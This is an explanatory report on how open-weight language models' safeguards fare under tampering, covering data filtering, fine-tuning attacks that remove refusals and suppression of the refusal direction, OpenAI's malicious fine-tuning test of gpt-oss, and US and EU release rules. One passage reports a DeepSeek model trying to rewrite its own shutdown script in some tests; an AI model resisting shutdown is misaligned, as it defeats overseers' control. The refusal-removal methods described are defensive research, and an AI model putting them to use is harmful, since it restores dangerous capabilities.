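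How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. But many people can find a scientific paper they can't understand or use. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for information better than non-experts, and suspect that the same is true of language models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less helpful than an unfiltered one, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

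O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### The contrary result on gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether this worked, they compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. They first removed both models' refusals so that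 the comparison would measure knowledge.

The two models did about equally well on biology, so the researchers concluded that cutting biology data had no substantial effect. They suggested that if having less of this data did not hold gpt-oss back, an attacker might not gain much by training it on more.

The result contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less directly than it seems to. After a dataset is halved, the remaining documents may still contain most of the same facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document with two or more suspicious terms. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini was also less controlled, because the two models presumably differed in more than their biology data, while O'Brien and colleagues' models shared the same design and amount of training. Casper and colleagues concluded from the two results that filtering can work but may be sensitive to the details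 of how it is done. Developers rarely publish those details, so companies' filters are difficult to compare.

Model size may also explain part of the difference. The gpt-oss model is about 17 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering, or whether models can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. If they can, a filter that works at 7 billion parameters might fail on the models developers worry about most.

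Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for removing knowledge of whole areas of science or engineering, and poorly for preventing behaviour such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because helping with a biological weapon requires precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, while abusive language requires no particular knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a model trained without material on attacking software would probably be bad at securing it.

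### Whether the training or the data is the obstacle

Most of these studies measure resistance in training steps, but Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues ran larger attacks, which took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs and would cost around $100 at $3 per GPU-hour to rent. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. A defence that multiplies the necessary training by ten may therefore add little to the attacker's bill.

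Data isn't much of an obstacle to removing refusals either, since ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A defence that raised the requirement to several thousand examples would inconvenience attackers, but the examples would only have to show compliance and wouldn't need to contain expert knowledge. Stronger refusals are mainly useful for preventing accidents and discouraging people who give up easily.

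Filtering makes obtaining data a bigger obstacle for attackers, who have to supply the knowledge the model is missing. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and estimate that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than the WMDP data, which is a fairly harmless substitute for it. Wallace and colleagues similarly thought that building some of the datasets they used to increase gpt-oss's biological abilities took more expertise than a novice would have.

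That is a better barrier than a few more hours of computing, but these estimates could be too optimistic. The WMDP figure includes the cost of writing the test, which an attacker wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a ready-made collection of scientific documents, and an attacker might gather something similar from published papers. They say nobody yet understands how the effort of building a dangerous dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

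Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data hinders novices more than experts. A novice who wants help with a biological weapon can't easily judge which papers matter or whether a document is accurate, so they could have great difficulty assembling the data needed to train that knowledge back in. An expert could assemble the data but has less need of the model. The barrier would fail if an expert did the training and published the resulting model, because a novice could then download it with the missing knowledge restored.

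## Why safety was usually tested on the unmodified model

To find out whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, a developer has to fine-tune the model and test it again, and few have reported doing so. The usual safety test of an open-weight model measures how often the released version refuses harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can change that rate. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI call this the "one key flaw" in such tests.

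### What developers reported in 2025

Casper and colleagues checked what the developers of popular open-weight models had published about safety. They ranked organisations by downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and took the top ten that had released a language model in 2025. They chose each organisation's most downloaded model family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard.

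| Safeguard | Model families whose developers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe material from training data | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

The one family with tampering tests was gpt-oss. None of the image and video generators in the survey had any.

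Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and they did not judge the quality of the work developers reported. A company might have fine-tuned its model and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. The survey therefore shows only that published tampering tests were rare, though people outside the company can't rely on a test they don't know about.

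In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reported much the same. Meta reported evaluating its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba published low compliance rates for Qwen2.5 on requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as the researchers knew, neither company had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

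Standard safety benchmarks also vary the prompt and leave the weights fixed. HarmBench, for example, compares ways of writing prompts that get past a model's refusals. A researcher could easily give the same requests to a fine-tuned model, but the benchmark doesn't require it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that most evaluations of risk search for inputs that produce harmful behaviour.

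### Releases in 2026

At least one more developer has since reported a fine-tuning test. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released the open-weight model Inkling on July 15, 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes its own safety tests of Inkling and a smaller version, further tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether harmful abilities could become easier to use because Inkling is accessible and easy to customise.

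Chinese developers have moved in the same direction. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, published guidance on releasing advanced open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was one of the nine families in the 2025 survey with no reported tampering tests. According to the guidance, Z.AI let vetted security partners test its newer GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but the description of that testing doesn't specify whether anyone fine-tuned the model.

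Anthropic published an analysis of GLM-5.3 on September 29. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the analysis, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. These figures are second-hand, but if the cost is right, many criminals could afford to remove the refusals that an ordinary safety test would have measured.

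DeepSeek announced a partial change on December 3. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that before the company releases a model openly, it will test the model without the filters that run on its own servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. A model tested without filters is closer to what a person gets by downloading the weights, but it still has its trained refusals. Neither Liu nor ChinaTechNews mentions a fine-tuning test.

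Government testers have also assessed models without changing their weights, as the British and American agencies did with Kimi K3. OpenAI is no longer alone in fine-tuning a model before deciding whether to release it, but this isn't yet standard practice.

### Hosted models and honest operators

Testing only prompts makes sense for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune, because the prompt is all an outsider can change. The best-known early chatbots were hosted, and developers may have carried the same tests over to open-weight models. This is an inference, since none of these studies traces the history, but some evidence supports it. Tse and colleagues reviewed an earlier risk framework for advanced AI and found that many of its procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. They warn developers against carrying over evaluation practices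 designed for closed models.

Habit can't be the whole explanation, because developers of open-weight models know before testing that they will publish the weights. Meta tried to provoke harmful behaviour from Llama 2 and Llama 3 before releasing them, but Che and colleagues found no report that these efforts included tampering.

Another likely reason is that much alignment research is about whether a model will behave well for an honest operator, not what happens when a hostile owner retrains it. This too is an inference from what the research covers. For example, Thinking Machines Lab had Apollo Research, one of its outside testers, look for scheming and sabotage by Inkling, dangers that come from the model rather than its user. Testers looking for scheming have to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour because that is what they are measuring, but to test for misuse by a hostile owner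 they have to change that behaviour, as the owner would.

But researchers had known since 2023 that honest companies can accidentally remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, so even a developer concerned only with honest customers had good reason to test its model after fine-tuning.

### Researchers who tested modified models early

Researchers already knew about the problem, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay either. Henderson and Mitchell proposed self-destructing models in 2022, and in October 2023 three teams showed that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals. Che and colleagues cite 17 studies, five of them from 2023, that used a small amount of fine-tuning to bring back abilities or behaviour that earlier training had suppressed.

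Most of the researchers who studied tampering did not decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss appeared in August 2025, 22 months after the October 2023 demonstrations. Casper and colleagues believed the report was the first of its kind for an advanced open-weight model.

### Cost and incentives

The practical difficulties are better documented. Casper and colleagues explain that testing every kind of tampering would take too much computing, because an attacker can vary the data, the training method and the amount of training. There was also no standard test to follow. Hossain and colleagues found that studies of tamper resistance used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, which made their results hard to compare.

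Large models add to the expense. Even with eight high-end GPUs, Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't use their own software to fine-tune the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. They had to write separate code and work with a compressed version.

These difficulties explain why developers didn't run thorough tests, but not why they reported none at all. Lermen and colleagues had removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, which any company able to train such a model could easily afford. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed less computing than the best prompt-based attacks. The lack of a standard is also a weaker excuse now that two research teams have released software for such tests. Casper and colleagues point out that neither package covers every kind of tampering, but a developer could learn a lot from either.

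Developers also have little to gain from testing a model after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, partly because such safeguards will only ever withstand some amount of tampering. They were discussing safeguards rather than tests, but it seems reasonable to infer that incentives to test are limited too. A test of the unmodified model usually gives the developer a low harmfulness rate to publish, whereas a fine-tuning test will probably give a high one, and no known method would reliably fix the problem before release. Publishing the high rate would embarrass the developer, and a competitor could avoid the same embarrassment by publishing nothing.

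Weak incentives probably explain most of the delay after October 2023, since by then developers could have run a simple test cheaply. Incentives may also affect which results developers publish. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both concluded that their models added little risk, and OpenAI said its findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. A developer with an alarming result would have less reason to publish it, so the published tests may understate the risk.

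Outside researchers can test any model they can download, but some companies discourage it. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder their testing.

### Fine-tuning as a test

Searching for prompts that elicit harmful replies can show only that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst reply found so far, because someone may later find a more effective prompt. Che and colleagues compared this problem to building design, in which engineers plan for loads several times greater than they expect. They proposed stressing language models similarly, by altering their weights or activations, and tested whether this gave a more cautious estimate of what a model might do.

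They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with one of eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology. They tried five prompt-based attacks and six kinds of tampering on each version, including fine-tuning on harmful and harmless text. The table shows how accurately the best version from each of four methods answered the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing would score 25%.

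| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best prompt attack on the circuit-breaking model raised its score by just two points, so a tester who used only prompts could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score to 66%, close to the original model's. TAR was the most resistant, but the TAR model had lost much of its basic fluency.

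On 64 of the 65 versions, the more effective of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied prompt attacks that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 versions. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of how the model would respond to attacks the testers hadn't seen. This makes fine-tuning useful to developers of closed models too, since outsiders may find prompts that the company missed.

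Che and colleagues also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success. If other models behave similarly, a developer might learn most of what it needs from a few well-chosen attacks. But all 65 versions came from one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on nine versions of the same model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine versions were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack reliably predicted success with the other.

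The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to open-weight models, because testing inputs and outputs alone does not let them assess the risks of modification.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test

In a malicious fine-tuning test, a developer fine-tunes its own model before release to try to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues published OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, the day the company released the model. They wanted to know how capable an expert attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and whether people could then do more with it than with existing models.

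Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

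The comparison models were three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology results show how misleading a test of the released model can be. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three.

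The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but not by much. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

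Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the attacks without hints. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. A well-resourced attacker looking for flaws in public code could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

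Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This uneven comparison gave gpt-oss an advantage in the biology scores, which makes their claim that gpt-oss added little risk more convincing. It also means the test can't show how much risk the other models already posed.

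The test may also have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss itself. The researchers had relatively little training data and used simple tools, and they did not try to restore the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out during pretraining. Attackers can keep working on the published weights with better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. The finding is an estimate of what was possible at the time, even though "worst-case" suggests a permanent limit.

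A more basic objection is that looking only at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow, can hide a large total increase. Ten successive releases could each add three points to a biology score and seem harmless compared with the one before, yet together they would add thirty. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

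The test also provides very little information about tamper resistance. OpenAI assumed that an attacker could remove the refusals, removed them itself, and measured what the model could do afterwards. That is the right test for a developer deciding whether to publish the weights, but the result is no better for a model whose safeguards take longer to remove.

### Measuring the safety gap

OpenAI's test took expert staff and a great deal of computing. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published free software for a simpler comparison in July 2025. It tests a model, removes the safeguards and tests it again. The main measure combines what the model knows with its willingness to help:

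$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons or cyberattacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is how much the model's effective dangerous capability changes when someone removes its safeguards.

Suppose a model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% without changing the model's accuracy, its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. A test of the original model would miss this entire safety gap of 54 percentage points.

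Dombrowski and colleagues compared original and modified versions of Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or, for all but the largest model, by suppressing the internal direction that controls refusal. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed. Earlier evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals covered models with 70 billion parameters, and these results extend it to one with 405 billion.

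The safety gap grew with model size in both families. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%. Suppose, for simplicity, that both complied with 5% of dangerous requests before tampering and 95% afterwards. Their effective dangerous capabilities would be about 3% and 4% before tampering, a difference a tester could easily dismiss, but 52% and 81% afterwards. A developer that tested only its unmodified models could wrongly conclude that larger models were no more dangerous than small ones, because refusals hid the larger models' greater knowledge. Tse and colleagues now recommend that developers estimate the gap before training, while they can still change the model's planned size.

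The measure is a rough guide to real danger. The knowledge questions are harmless and multiple-choice, while the dangerous requests call for written answers, so a model can do well on the questions without being able to give useful help with the requests. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two scores may overestimate the danger. A model that guessed every answer and refused nothing would still score 25%.

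Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide damage. After fine-tuning, the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in the larger models. Suppressing the refusal direction caused almost no loss of quality. The researchers tested only two model families, neither designed to resist tampering, so they couldn't say how large the gap would be for a model with such safeguards.

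## What release rules assumed about safeguards

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote that discussions of AI regulation had largely focused on "the regime where 'frontier models' are unmodifiable by adversaries". Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. If release rules in general made that assumption, they applied to a version of the model that an attacker could cheaply replace with a modified one. The main documents from 2023 to 2025 only partly support this criticism.

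Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence, with a guide for developers. That September, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing AI developers. Their outline is listed in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the report on open weights that the order had requested. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in July 2025.

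| Document | Passage | Assumption about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Senators' proposal, 2023 | Licences "conditioned on developers maintaining risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance" and incident reporting | People will use the model that the developer tested |
| Llama 2 licence, 2023 | Users must "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy for the Llama Materials" | People may change the model but will keep to the terms |
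| US executive order, 2023 | Published weights carry risks "such as the removal of safeguards within the model" | People can remove safeguards |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Evidence "not sufficient to definitively determine" that restrictions are warranted | People can remove safeguards, but the added risk does not yet justify limits |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" | People will attack safeguards, so developers must make them hold |

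### Licensing the tested model

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. A licensed company would have to test its models before deployment and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit it. Their outline has no provision on fine-tuning, on publishing weights, or on testing a model again after someone changes it.

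Incident reports might have revealed some modified models, but a developer can report only what it learns about. The senators also wanted export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China and Russia. Publishing a model's weights transfers it to every country at once, and the outline leaves open whether a licensed company could publish them.

Qi and colleagues used this proposal as their example. They accepted that attackers might be unable to modify GPT-4, but they had just shown that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were easy to modify. They considered investment in how a model behaves in use "largely moot" without some protection during fine-tuning.

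The criticism applies more to the text than to the senators. In June 2023 they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak of the company's first LLaMA model, so they knew that a developer could lose control of a model's weights. A short outline also leaves most of the detail for later, and a regulator with the power to set testing conditions could have required a fine-tuning test. Congress did not enact the proposal, so nobody found out whether the regulator would have required one.

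### Relying on terms of use

Meta expected others to modify Llama 2. The licence lets people "create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model, and the guide recommends fine-tuning it for particular products. The model card, a technical summary that Meta published with the weights, tells developers to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before deployment.

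The licence also binds users to a policy that prohibits uses such as terrorism, fraud and malware. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version has to pass on the licence too. Meta can end the licence of someone who breaks it, and that person must then delete the model. But the 2023 policy did not forbid users to remove Llama 2's refusals. In September 2024, Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 added a ban on deliberately removing safety measures.

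Testing was sensible advice for an honest company, because it could have shown whether harmless fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. However, the licence did not require it. The policy did require developers to tell users about known dangers, but a company that never tested would know of few dangers to disclose.

Terms of use do much less to stop an attacker. Meta would have to learn of the breach, identify the person and perhaps sue in another country, and it still couldn't be sure that every copy was gone. People have openly published thousands of models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, although some of the original models' licences allow this.

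Qi and colleagues suggested that licences require technical measures. A licence could require a fine-tuned version to pass the developer's safety checks before anyone releases it. It could also require whoever fine-tunes the model to add safety examples to the training data, or to use a training method that limits how far the model's answers drift from the original's. These terms could prevent many accidents, because an honest company would probably follow them. Qi and colleagues expected the terms to be difficult to enforce against attackers, and wanted more research on safeguards that are hard to remove.

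### Accepting a known risk

The Biden administration's order shows that the US government knew about the problem in the same month that Qi and colleagues published their results. Its definition of a powerful "dual-use" model covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the order's reporting duties by training a model to refuse. The order also required the Commerce Department to study the risks of people fine-tuning published models or removing the models' safeguards.

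The resulting NTIA report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), accepted that developers who publish weights cannot take them back or moderate their use, but it advised against restricting publication at that time. The NTIA compared open-weight models with closed models and other technologies, and found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of growing risk and keep the ability to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

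A policy of waiting for evidence depends on someone collecting it. In January 2025, less than six months after the report, President Trump revoked Biden's order, ending reporting duties that could have supplied some of that evidence. Developers then decided for themselves whether to release their models. That August, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, tested the resulting model and decided to publish gpt-oss.

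### What the EU code requires

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose models the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act exempts many open models from some of its other duties, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk.

The chapter requires a company to consider its release strategy when it chooses safeguards, so a developer that publishes weights can't rely on a filter that users can leave out. The company's testers must also try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and the chapter lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. They must also consider whether someone could get around the safeguards or switch them off.

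This is the clearest answer in any of these documents to Qi and colleagues' criticism, but the duty is vague. It sets no number of training steps, sum of money or level of expertise that a "sufficiently robust" safeguard must withstand. The best methods for protecting refusals have lasted several hundred training steps in outside tests. A company could argue that this is enough for a model of modest ability, and the EU's AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

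No known method of protecting refusals would plausibly be enough for a very capable open-weight model. The developer would have to show that the model isn't dangerous without its refusals, filter the dangerous knowledge out of its training data, or keep the weights private. The chapter's examples of safeguards include data filtering and staged access as well as refusal training.

The chapter binds only the companies that signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French open-weight developer Mistral signed, but Meta refused. A company that didn't sign must still obey the Act, though it can propose another way to show that it complies. Most people who remove a model's refusals will have no duties under the Act, because those duties apply only above a high threshold of computing power.

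### The American exemption of August 2026

The United States now has a system for reviewing advanced models before release, but it reportedly covers only closed ones. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that called for voluntary government testing, and on August 4 officials described the resulting framework to AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cited several people briefed at the meetings, the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, citing three unnamed people.

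Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", so even the makers of closed models could not be sure which of their models were covered.

Reports differ slightly on which open models are exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described an exemption for models made by American companies. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the same exemption in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), but added that the review covered only closed American models, which would also exempt Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, also understood the exemption to cover both countries' models, and argued for reviewing both.

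The White House gave no public reason. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that a safety review would be "pretty toothless" for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. It suggested that the administration more likely wanted to encourage American companies to publish models that compete with China's. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested" in building up American open-source AI.

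In July, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open weights. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption on the ground that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties. It argued that treating them identically would create paperwork without giving equal protection. The lifecycles do differ, but that seems a better reason to review open models earlier than not to review them. The government can act against a closed model after its release, as it did in June with an export control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, but it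 can prevent general access to an open-weight model only before publication.

Such a review is also useful for models whose safeguards can be removed. The government would learn little from testing an open model's refusals, but the framework's main purpose is to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model keeps most of that ability when someone removes its refusals.

The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua reported that open models could face review if their abilities advanced suddenly. The administration does not appear to have announced either change since.

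The framework itself has remained secret. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in a letter to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

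The exemption matters more if the review is not voluntary in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only, and Xinhua reported that some in the industry thought it risky to release a model without a review. If they are right, a company that publishes weights avoids a delay that its closed competitors face. Critics quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) worried that this would give Chinese developers an advantage, because so many of the best open models are Chinese.

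Two later developments have not changed the exemption. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its commitments cover how a company runs itself and wouldn't by themselves stop anyone from altering a published model. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*), which suggests that it doesn't consider that access secure.

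### The marginal risk argument

The NTIA's reasoning resembles a more detailed argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). The paper counts only the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If a scammer can find a fraud script online, a model that has lost its refusals and writes the same script adds little risk.

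They then consider existing defences. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and a software company can fix a flaw no matter how an attacker found it. A model that makes attacks easier may cause little extra harm if these defences still work, or if defenders can use the same model to improve them.

The next premise is that research had not established how much risk open models added. Kapoor and colleagues found this when they reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the added risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators had made such images easier to produce, and the defences were poor.

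Finally, they argue that openness has large benefits. It spreads control over AI among more people, lets outsiders study models and allows users to adapt them. Restricting release would immediately sacrifice some of these benefits to prevent a harm of unknown size, so they argue that supporters of a restriction should first show that open release adds enough risk to justify the loss.

This argument doesn't depend on refusals surviving fine-tuning, because the risk a model adds can be assessed with its refusals removed. But Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence insufficient, which is different from finding that the risk was low. Their argument favours open release in the meantime only if one accepts that the burden of proof belongs to those who want restrictions.

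Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, based on the models available by early 2024. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack ability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in exploiting a browser flaw, which fits that estimate. The risk therefore needs to be assessed again with current models.

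This affects what a fair comparison looks like, but it doesn't refute the method, which would give a different answer if the facts changed. A closed model of equal ability comes with filters, monitoring and the threat of a ban, so an open-weight model adds any misuse those controls would have stopped. Defenders gain too, and a lag of several months gives software companies time to use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open one, though this helps only if they install the fixes in time.

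Kapoor and colleagues list the inability to withdraw a model among the distinctive features of open release. If an assessment at release underestimates the danger, the mistake lasts for as long as the model is useful to criminals. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service.

The irreversibility of a release matters most for the first open model that can give serious help with, say, a biological weapon. Once such a model is available, withholding another with the same ability prevents little. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

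Comparing each new model with the last one can hide a large total increase in risk, because the baseline can rise with every release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this about their own test of gpt-oss. Kapoor and colleagues' method largely avoids the problem because it defines existing risk as the risk without open models. Developers have often used a different baseline. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, compared Inkling with existing open-weight models. The EU code's duty to protect weights against theft also has a rising baseline, because it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

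A single developer has some excuse for using the rising baseline. It can't withdraw its competitors' models, and if one of them is just as capable, holding back its own model protects hardly anyone. A government can set rules for many developers at once, so it should also consider the total risk.

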